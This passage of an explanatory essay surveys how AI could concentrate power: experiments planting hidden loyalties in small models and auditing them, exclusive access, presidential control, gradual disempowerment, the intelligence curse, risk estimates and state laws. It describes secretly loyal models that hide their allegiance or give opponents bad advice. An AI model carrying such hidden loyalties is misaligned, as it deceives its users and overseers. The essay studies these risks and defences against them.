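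An automated auditor that had been told everything brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the loyal models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training. An auditor who knows exactly what to look for may therefore find it in a model that hasn't been trained to be loyal.

The training data revealed much more. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read random samples of 100 conversations and rate how worrying they were. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less accurately than when they were more common. At that proportion, a sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one harmful example. The loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the relevant conversations after the data were diluted.

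Davidson and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Auditors with access to the training data identified a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

These experiments fall far short of showing that a secretly loyal army is possible. The Qwen models were small, and they could only encourage a person who already held extreme views. Nobody tested whether they could plan over months, control machines or pass a loyalty to a successor. People also installed the loyalty by choosing the training data, which left evidence. But the results give buyers less reason to expect that they could find a hidden loyalty just by asking the model enough questions.

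### Exclusive access

A small group could also use AI to seize power without the army using any AI. The group would need exclusive access, meaning control of AI systems that are far better than those available to anyone else.

Control of the best AI could narrow in two stages. First, rising costs might leave only a few companies able to build it, or a government might merge those companies into a single national project for security reasons. An intelligence explosion could then widen the leader's advantage. Second, managers inside the leading project might restrict dangerous capabilities to a handful of people, while AI replaces the researchers who once needed access. Davidson and colleagues think executives could exempt themselves from the restrictions by saying they need full access to do their jobs.

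The people who remained would have AI equivalent to a huge staff of strategists, lawyers, hackers and weapons designers. They could use it to win elections, find gaps in a constitution or develop weapons in secret. They might also use it to convince soldiers that a coup had already succeeded, which Singh's account suggests could be enough for it to succeed. The AI would provide a decisive advantage only if it were better than the best human experts at such work and much better than other people's AI.

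Competition is the main obstacle to concentrating power with AI. Davidson and two colleagues count more than 20 groups that have trained the most expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Competitors can often copy a capability cheaply a year or two later, and spies may steal a model. The researchers still think the forces that favour concentration are stronger. Their argument depends mainly on AI taking over AI research, which it had not done by late 2026.

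The three dangers can reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI researchers could build secret loyalties into other systems. A secretly loyal system could do its best work for its master while giving bad advice to its master's opponents.

### AI and presidential power

In an October 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that American presidents could legally gain much of this control with AI that already exists or will within a few years.

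Rozenshtein describes four ways AI could expand what presidents do. Presidents could treat a constant threat of AI attacks as a permanent emergency, enforce laws against every offender, flood public debate with personalised messages, and conduct military operations too fast and too secretly for Congress to oversee.

A shortage of staff limits how strictly a government can enforce its laws. Suppose a million people break a minor rule each year and officials have time to pursue 10,000 of them. The officials have to choose which cases to pursue, and they can ignore trivial ones. AI might let them pursue every case. If legislators had set a harsh penalty because they expected officials to use it rarely, the law would then be far more severe than they intended.

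AI could also give presidents more control over their officials. According to the unitary executive theory, which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, all executive power belongs to the president. But no president can supervise nearly 3 million employees, who may delay an order, misunderstand it or quietly resist it. President Truman predicted that his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders and "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein suggests that a model trained on a president's speeches and decisions could check every memo and draft rule against the president's likely wishes.

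The US government has already taken a small step in this direction. In early 2025, the Trump administration asked federal employees to accept new conditions or resign, and its Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model from Meta to sort their replies. Rozenshtein points out that the government could apply the same technology to all of its employees' messages.

Sorting emails is much easier than running a government, and Rozenshtein's other examples are mostly imagined. Courts might also reject some of the legal arguments a president would need, and a model that predicts a president's wishes can be wrong. The people who trained the model would influence thousands of decisions that the president never saw, so some of the power taken from officials could go to an AI company.

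Rozenshtein does not oppose AI in government and thinks it could make services faster and fairer. The lecture's main point is that slow and independent-minded officials protect the public from tyranny, even though they make government less efficient. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter thought the subject had received too little attention, and in May 2026 they proposed a research programme on it in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*.

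### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice matter, but so does the human labour needed to run factories, tax offices and armies. If AI replaces that labour, people lose influence even if they keep their formal rights, and this can happen without anyone plotting it.

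In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Businesses therefore mostly pay people to make things that other people want. If wages fell towards zero, people would have less to spend, unless they owned shares or the government gave them money. More of the economy might then serve AI companies, their owners, and machines.

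States depend on people in similar ways. Citizens pay taxes, and police officers and soldiers can refuse to act against the public. Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all three kinds of dependence, and better surveillance to make protests easier to stop.

A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to a competitor that uses AI to make decisions faster. A government may likewise fear falling behind a rival state that does this. Limiting automation is therefore another collective action problem. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which leads to more automation.

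At first, this would benefit the people who own and control AI, and might concentrate power in that small group. Kulveit and colleagues think the group could eventually lose control too, because AI would be doing too much, too quickly, for anyone to oversee.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. They use "the intelligence curse" to mean that these organisations lose the incentive to invest in people once AI produces the wealth instead.

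Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools, which raises the pupils' future earnings by $50 billion. With a 30% income tax, it gets back $15 billion, a profit of $5 billion. If AI takes most of the jobs, the same schools might raise earnings by only $10 billion. The government then gets back $3 billion and loses $7 billion. It may still pay for schools because voters demand them or because it thinks education is good in itself, but it no longer has a financial reason.

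Drago and Laine compare a government that relies on AI companies for revenue to a rentier state, which lives on income from a natural resource such as oil rather than on taxes from its citizens. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A rapid rise in the share from AI companies would be a warning sign.

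"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that the intelligence curse will be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out while AI keeps improving. Unlike oil, AI could also do the work of teachers and soldiers.

### What oil wealth has done to governments

The political resource curse is the claim that wealth from natural resources makes governments less accountable. The evidence is strongest for oil and gas. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. But the evidence that oil harms existing democracies was mixed, and some studies found that oil made them more stable.

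Some researchers dispute even the first finding. Many oil-rich autocracies are in the Middle East, and they might have been autocratic without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to separate the effect of oil from lasting differences between countries. They used records going back to 1800 and found no evidence of a curse. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined that analysis. They argue that the curse appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect profits that had previously gone to foreign companies.

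*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic, though some of this probably reflects the general spread of democracy in the period. The better evidence is that after 15 years their democracy scores had risen by about nine points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, and protests for democracy became more common. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

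The increase was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and about eight in those that peaked earlier, though the eight-point increase could have been due to chance. This fits the idea that oil does the most political harm when the state collects the profits. AI profits currently go to private companies, so their political effect may depend on how governments tax them. A government that collected a large share might depend less on its citizens, while one that collected little might become weaker than the companies.

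Outcomes in oil-rich countries vary widely around the average. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 for each citizen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had about the same resource income per person as each other, and both have had long-serving autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to nine per 1,000 births in Oman, but were still at 109 in Equatorial Guinea, down from 263.

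The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, arguing that Oman's rulers spent money on the public because they feared an uprising. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work as well against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and they think democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse. The evidence from oil therefore gives established democracies some reason for hope, but it is more worrying for people who already live under an autocrat.

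### Would the machines still need people?

AI runs on hardware that people have to build, power and repair. Data centres need electricity and cooling, and their best chips come mainly from TSMC. A ruler who replaced every soldier with AI would still depend on technicians at home and suppliers abroad.

A ban on selling chips would limit a lasting regime more than a coup, because the ban could take months to have much effect, while a coup may be over in days. A ruler with enough spare parts might use those months to find other suppliers or force people back to work.

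Automation could also make the remaining workers more powerful. Suppose AI takes over 99% of a million essential jobs. A ruler could more easily watch the other 10,000 people and pay them well, but each would be harder to replace, and they could organise far more easily than a million people could. OpenAI's employees had this kind of influence in 2023. Drago and Laine expect better robots to reduce the need for even these workers. If they are right, the cost and skill of robots will matter as much as the intelligence of AI models.

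### Would rivals keep each other in check?

Other companies, courts, legislatures and foreign governments could use AI too. A legislature with good AI advisers could find loopholes before a president used them, and one company's models could help test another's. If several developers' models remain similarly capable, as they were until late 2026, exclusive access to the most capable models is unlikely and secret loyalties are easier to find.

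Competition between AI developers does less to prevent singular loyalty, because a president who wanted obedient machines could buy them from whichever company agreed to supply them. Rivalry between countries can make this more likely, since an army that fears a foreign rival has a reason to automate quickly and test less. The balance of force within a country also matters, because a company with equally capable AI but no weapons could do little once machines controlled the capital.

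### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out organised resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but few in which a loss provokes people to reverse it. Jedlička thinks such a smooth decline is unlikely because, in the past, new technologies have often met opposition that changed how people used them.

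People may also act on what they expect AI to do. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them might strike or elect a government that restricts it, long before it can do their jobs. Jedlička calls a sudden social change of this kind a "social singularity".

There is already some resistance, such as the votes against data centres in November 2026. But those voters were deciding about buildings near their homes. Automating an army or a tax office may provoke less opposition because few people see it happen.

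Jedlička shows that the future is less predictable than a steady decline would suggest, but doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Conflict could help a would-be ruler. Davidson and colleagues note that political instability makes coups more likely, and a government might use unrest to justify more surveillance and faster automation. Strikes and refusals become less effective as AI takes over the work, so people who want to keep their influence would do best to act while governments and employers still need them.

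## How likely is control by a very small group?

No small group has ever controlled the whole world, so any estimate of how likely this is has to rest on judgement rather than historical frequency. One of the most detailed estimates is in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter under the pen name nonplus (2026). It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

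That figure assumes two things. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and researchers solve the alignment problem.

### Who would be in control?

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest contributions come from routes where an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and routes where a democracy's elected leader allies with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

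An autocrat who already rules with a small winning coalition does not need a coup at home. The obstacle is that companies in democracies now lead in AI, but theft could erase that lead. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano warns that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, was speaking as a private citizen. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

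In the second route, a president supplies an army and legal authority, and a company supplies the AI. In the Acemoglu–Egorov–Sonin model, a pair like this is unstable unless the two are exactly equal in power, so one might later remove the other, leaving an even smaller ruling group.

A group that seized one country would still have to expand its power to control the future. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best way to rule the world might be to stage a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in AI, and expand from there. A forecast of world control therefore has to include the chance that the expansion fails.

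### How guesses become a percentage

The November estimate combines direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, though more detailed ones. An invented example shows how such a combination can work.

Suppose a route requires one country to get far ahead in AI (30% likely), its leader to gain sole command of that AI (40% likely if the first step happens), and everyone else to fail to reverse this (50% likely if both steps happen). Multiplying the three gives 6%. If the forecaster's direct guess for the whole route was 10%, and the two estimates get equal weight, the final estimate is 8%.

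Breaking the route into steps lets critics identify which step looks wrong. But it adds no new observations, and small changes in the steps' probabilities compound. If each step were 10 percentage points more likely, the overall probability would be 12% instead of 6%, and few people could say with confidence which set of inputs was better. Given this uncertainty, the wide ranges nonplus gives are unsurprising.

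### What the two assumptions do to the figure

The overall chance also depends on how likely the two assumptions are. Suppose three readers all accept the 23%. They also agree that the chance of control by fewer than 25 people is 1% if superintelligence never arrives and 2% if it arrives but alignment fails, since a misaligned AI would probably not obey anyone.

| Reader | Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Both | Overall chance of control by fewer than 25 people |
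|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 4% |
| Second | 70% | 50% | 35% | 9% |
| Third | 90% | 80% | 72% | 17% |

The second reader's answer is 35% × 23% + 35% × 2% + 30% × 1%, or about 9%. The third reader's answer is four times the first reader's, although the two agree about everything that would happen once people had a superintelligence they could control.

Both assumptions are very uncertain. Christiano told Patel that, if nothing slows development, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control one. Several approaches together might do better, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

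Progress on alignment can raise the overall estimate. If the second reader came to think alignment was 80% likely to succeed instead of 50%, their estimate would rise from 9% to about 13%. That could still be good news, because the chance of a superintelligence that nobody controls would fall from 35% to 14%.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

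The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity of only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments took no further AI-specific measures, and once assuming that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

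Power centralisation came fourth in average severity, scoring 3.47 out of 5, but the top three all scored 3.49, so the ranking means little. Experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures and an 11% chance with them. New measures made a larger difference for "competitive dynamics", the danger that developers or states release unsafe systems in a race, lowering the chance from about 17% to 7%. One expert thought power centralisation would persist because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% of all the experts included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

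The 18% and the 23% describe different events, so the first does not support the second. The study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a global collapse of democracy, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. AI could easily cause a loss of that size while thousands of people and institutions still shared power. The study also covers five years instead of a century, and it does not assume superintelligence or successful alignment.

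The 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25% shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but does not measure their accuracy. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Experts also disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and they had no historical record to start from for some risks, including power centralisation.

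The comparison between the two sets of assumptions needs similar care because the study left "pragmatic" measures undefined to avoid steering the answers. One expert may have imagined a reporting rule and another the break-up of a large company.

### A simulated race between companies and the public

A simulation posted on an internet forum gives a much darker forecast. It compares the growing power of AI companies with the public's ability to react, and its author puts the chance of a "stable autocracy" within 20 years at 55% to 65%. In a stable autocracy, ten or fewer entities hold over 60% of the world's effective economic power, and ordinary democratic means cannot reverse this. This standard is looser than the one behind the 23% estimate, because ten companies or states could contain far more than 25 people with a say.

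In the simulation, the companies' share of power grows with their lead in capability, their market share and the value of the work their AI takes over from people. The most important number on this side is how much a lead in AI research feeds on itself. On the public's side, people take about 1.5 years to recognise mass unemployment as a crisis, and legislators take another 2.5 years to respond. Lobbying then weakens the laws:

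effective reaction = strength of the laws × (1 − share lost to lobbying).

If the laws have half of their possible strength and lobbying removes 90% of their effect, the public's reaction is only 5% of its maximum. If lobbying removes 50%, the reaction is five times as strong, at 25%. The simulation's effective reaction stays below 8% in every scenario, so the answer depends heavily on the share lost to lobbying, which the author admits has the least evidence behind it.

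The author based that share on how fast lobbying has grown, including a roughly sevenfold increase at OpenAI in one year. But OpenAI started from only $260,000, and five more years of sevenfold growth would bring its lobbying to an absurd total of about $30 billion a year. Spending is also a poor measure of influence, as the AI industry's donors found in the 2026 elections. The simulation limits how much of a law's effect lobbying can remove, but it treats AI companies as largely united, even though some of them fund rival political committees.

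In the forecast, the companies' share of power passes 60% in 2031 if AI takes over jobs at the fastest rate considered, and in 2038 or 2041 at slower rates. The last chance to intervene ends around 2027. The author would not be surprised if specific dates were wrong by three to five years, so that chance could last until 2032 or might already have gone. The author also gives four ways the forecast could fail, with probabilities that add up to 50%. If these are alternatives to a stable autocracy, adding its probability brings the total to more than 100%.

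The simulation still shows what a pessimist has to believe. Delays of four years make little difference if companies gain power slowly, and strong laws don't help much if companies can make them ineffective. Someone who expects a better outcome should be able to say which of the simulation's numbers is wrong.

### Can a government stop a company?

The 8% estimate for company leaders alone is fairly low because nonplus expects governments to notice when a domestic company is gaining too much power, and to be able to stop it. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon partly tests this expectation.

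Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier's products out of defence work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

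A month earlier, in August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two designations rested on different laws, so the appeals court could uphold one even though the California court had ruled against the other. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

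That argument has some force. An army that relies on a model has reason to worry if its developer can change the model's behavior, and the extreme case would be a model with a secret loyalty. Many people would also prefer elected officials to decide how the military uses what it buys. But every developer can influence the models it trains, so a government could make the same argument against any company whose terms it disliked.

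The case shows that a government can punish a leading AI company and successfully defend the punishment in court. It is much weaker evidence that a government could stop one from becoming too powerful, because a company that loses military business can still train better models and sell them to other customers. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, but Anthropic's share sale went ahead that month.

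The Pentagon could also exclude Anthropic without losing much because OpenAI and Google had models of similar quality. If one company got as far ahead as Cotra fears, excluding it would hurt the government more than the company. The government would instead have to seize the company's computers or take the company over, and the dispute did not show whether the government would manage that in time.

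Officials also can't always see what a company is doing. Anthropic stated its terms openly, but a company planning to seize power would presumably hide its intentions. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards. It names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. That month, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the securities regulator earlier in the year.

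### When the danger is the government

A government strong enough to restrain every AI company might be strong enough to misuse their AI. The Pentagon dispute was about weapons that work without soldiers and surveillance that takes few officials to run. These are among the tools a president would need to rule without broad support. One company's refusal to supply them may not prevent such rule if a competitor will, and punishing the company that refuses gives its competitors a reason to supply them.

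Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, expects governments to take over AI companies partly or completely, with the executive branch controlling the models' goals and release dates. Officials have begun to make some such decisions. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim criticises the White House for deciding by itself who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities, and adds that Trump's supporters would dislike a Democratic president having this much discretion.

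Stronger state control could therefore lower one part of the 23% and raise another. If it cut the risk from company leaders from 8 points to 4 but raised the remaining 15 points to 20, the total would rise slightly, to 24%. Whether the total rises or falls depends largely on whether courts and legislators can restrain the officials in charge. In the Anthropic case, one court restrained them and another did not, and the process took months, which may be too slow during an intelligence explosion.

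### What should change the estimates?

This forecast expresses a degree of belief, as do the Delphi averages and the simulation's inputs. A weather forecaster who gives a 23% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about 23 of every 100 such days, but there will not be 100 centuries with superintelligence in which to check this forecast.

Evidence can still make such a belief more or less reasonable. If an event is twice as likely in a world heading for control by a few people as in one that is not, it should raise an estimate of 23% to about 37%. If it is half as likely, the estimate should fall to 13%. It is hard to judge how much more likely any real event is in one kind of world than in the other.

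The gap between the best AI and the rest deserves the most attention, as long as the comparison includes unreleased models. Estimates should rise if the gap keeps widening as AI takes over more research, and fall if several companies stay close in capability throughout. The first route would become more likely if an autocracy stole a leading model, or if evidence showed that its own developers were catching up. For the second route, the important signs are a president gaining personal control over what a leading model will refuse to do, or an army adopting machines that take orders from one office.

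The simulation's author also names developments that would lower the estimate, including strict limits on lobbying before 2027, an energy shortage that slows AI, much slower automation of manual work, and a court or regulator breaking up a leading AI company before it dominates its market. A government takeover of such a company would be harder to interpret, because it would remove a private rival to the state and give the company's AI to whoever runs the state.

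## What could law and public institutions do?

Someone who already controlled the best AI could ignore most rules, so a law against concentrated power has to take effect before anyone gains that control. In early December 2026, few such laws existed. Competition law applied to AI companies as to any other, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, had been in force since January. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that were due to apply from January 2027. Almost everything else was a bill or a proposal.

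### Competition law and investment ties

US antitrust law forbids price-fixing, mergers that substantially reduce competition, and unfair methods of keeping a monopoly. The FTC and the Justice Department enforce it in court, and states and injured companies can also sue. The law does not stop a company from becoming dominant by making a better product, so a developer that got far ahead through its own research might not violate it.

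Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020, and the court ordered remedies in September 2025. At tenfold growth a year, effective training compute would increase about 80,000-fold in that time. The remedies did eventually cover AI, since the court barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. Competition law can keep a market open to rivals, but probably not during an intelligence explosion.

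Legislators could go further and limit investment ties, for example by barring a cloud company from owning part of a developer it supplies. But this could reduce competition. Anthropic grew with money from Amazon and Google, and if a ban had blocked that money in 2023, OpenAI might now have one fewer serious rival.

Companies could also get around such a limit with loans, leases and guarantees instead of shares. Broadcom's debt guarantee, for example, would give it a reason to want Anthropic to grow even if it owned no Anthropic stock. A limit on voting rights would not affect Amazon, whose shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary vote. A ban on particular conduct, such as a supplier using one customer's confidential plans to help another, might work better, but regulators would have to inspect private contracts to enforce it.

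### Public compute

A government could buy compute and offer it to researchers and small companies. California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan a public cloud service called CalCompute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The consortium's 14 unpaid members would include academics, union representatives and technology experts. Their plan is due by January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it.

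Even a generous public budget would be small by the standards of frontier developers. If a state spent $500 million a year on compute, that would equal about eight days of Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026. It could help universities test existing models, but not build competing ones. Opponents could weaken the service by cutting its budget. The law also lets the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute, so CalCompute could come to depend on the companies it was meant to counterbalance.

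### Bargaining over information

AI developers rely on news, research and art that other people produce. Copying this work costs almost nothing, so in an open market its price falls towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that producers pool their work and bargain as a group. They could ask for payment, reports on how a developer uses the work, or limits on what the developer builds with it.

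Suppose 1,000 publishers cover much the same news. Losing one would cost a developer only $10,000 a year, because the others carry the same stories, but losing all of them would cost $1 billion. If the publishers bargain separately, they can charge at most $10 million in total, but if they bargain together, they can ask for up to $1 billion, or $1 million each.

However, a publisher can earn even more by leaving the group. Once the other 999 refuse to sell, the developer might pay the remaining publisher hundreds of millions of dollars for news it can't get elsewhere. The group therefore needs binding contracts, which could make it look like an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues want the FTC and the Justice Department to issue a "safe harbor", a rule stating which groups may bargain together. They accept that a very strong group of producers could become a harmful cartel too.

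Producers would have to enforce their terms by blocking unauthorised copying and suing developers. US courts have not yet settled how far developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. Licence fees could also entrench the richest developers, because newcomers could not afford them. One suggestion in the paper is to let everyone except the market leaders use some of the pooled work freely.

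Collective bargaining would probably spread income more than control. A developer that paid writers well would still decide what its models do and who can use them. Limits on how their work is used could give producers some say, but a developer desperate for an advantage might pay more to avoid those limits.

### Making developers sell their best models

Ajeya Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell anyone any model they use internally, to stop a company from secretly using a much better model than everyone else has. Current competition law would rarely require such sales. Vincent and colleagues note that in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court worried that heavy intervention in network industries could reduce the incentive to invest. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to require them.

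The rule would need outside inspectors, as Cotra acknowledges, because customers cannot see which models a company's own staff use. The inspectors would also have to check that the company was not selling a weaker version of its internal model under the same name.

A company required to give customers access to its model could comply and still keep most of the benefit. If it reserved 95% of its chips for itself, customers could run far fewer copies of the model than the company could. It could also charge a price that few customers could pay. An effective rule would have to cover price and capacity as well as access, which would mean regulating the company much like an electricity network.

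The biggest drawback of Cotra's rule is that it would also apply to dangerous models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. If Anthropic's own staff were using it, the rule as worded would have required the company to sell it to anyone, including criminals.

### Sharing capabilities with public bodies

Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing different capabilities with different people. No single person or office should have sole access to a dangerous capability, but some dangerous capabilities should not be sold to the public.

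| What the AI can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Plan political and other strategy | The public where possible, and otherwise at least company staff and directors, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Do AI research | The company's employees and auditors, so that they can detect secret loyalties |
| Find security flaws | People who protect critical systems, before anyone else |
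| Design weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

Governments could require companies to give legislators access to their AI, either through regulation or as a condition of government contracts. Legislators could then use the AI to check a company's claims for themselves. But they would need technical staff, and each new user would add to the risk of a leak.

A president could limit overseers' access by declaring a capability secret, or a company could give them a slower or secretly disloyal version. Giving several independent bodies access would make this harder, since they could compare results. Auditors would also need the training data and code, because Lamerton and Roger found that questioning a model may reveal nothing.

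### Keeping control of military AI divided

To prevent misuse of state power, Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need approval from several senior officers, and judges might be able to veto them. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and forbid officials to use government AI for party advantage.

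Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of delivering systems with a secret loyalty. If an army buys from only one, there is a 10% chance that its whole automated force is disloyal. If it buys equal shares from three, the chance that at least one share is disloyal rises to 27%, but the chance that two or more are disloyal falls to about 3%. The disloyal shares would also have to be loyal to the same person to act together.

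This protection works only if the suppliers are independent of one another. If three manufacturers all used the same company's AI to design their systems, a secret loyalty in that AI could spread to the systems of all three. A buyer would have to check which AI was used to design each product, as well as which company was selling it.

A US legislature could enforce these rules through the military budget, and courts could hear challenges to illegal orders. The main drawbacks are expense and delay. Commanders would reasonably ask for exceptions where seconds matter, such as missile defence, and a president who wanted sole command could try to extend the exceptions to everything else. If the president also chose all the officers whose approval the rules required, that requirement would do little to limit the president's power.

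Davidson and colleagues expected some protections to last because a government cannot change a contract's terms on its own. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this argument less convincing, since a government can punish a company for its terms and buy from a competitor. Their other reasons are stronger. Many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power may never plan a coup without one. Powerful people also have reason to support limits while they don't know which of them will end up in control.

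### The state laws against secrecy

Outsiders need to know what a group is doing before they can resist it. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. These laws apply in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California and New York count a model as "frontier" if training it took more than 10^26 operations.

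| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

All three require developers to publish a safety framework and report to state officials on the risks of models they use internally. In California and New York, these reports are normally due every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the state must agree to the change. Officials could learn from these reports that a company was keeping its best AI to itself.

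New York is creating an office to receive the reports, and the developers will pay its costs (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). In Illinois, incident reports go to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Illinois was also the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

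The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Fines could still hurt if they damaged a company's reputation or if the state counted many separate violations.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws create a national standard in practice, because developers operate in these states as well as elsewhere. There is little evidence yet of what the laws achieve. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028, and both will omit companies' names.

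### How legislators weakened the state laws

Earlier versions of two of these laws were stricter. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. The California Legislature also decided to keep risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Officials can read summaries, but journalists and competitors cannot.

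The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It would also have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes. The final law contains neither rule. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection may have been fair, but the amendments removed the rules that would have constrained developers most.

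Federal law could still replace all three. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review reports. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's separate standard conflicts with the administration's wish for a single federal one. A federal law need not be weaker. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* outlines a draft bill under which independent organisations would verify safety.

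### What the state laws leave out

None of these laws treats a seizure of power as a danger in itself. The California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

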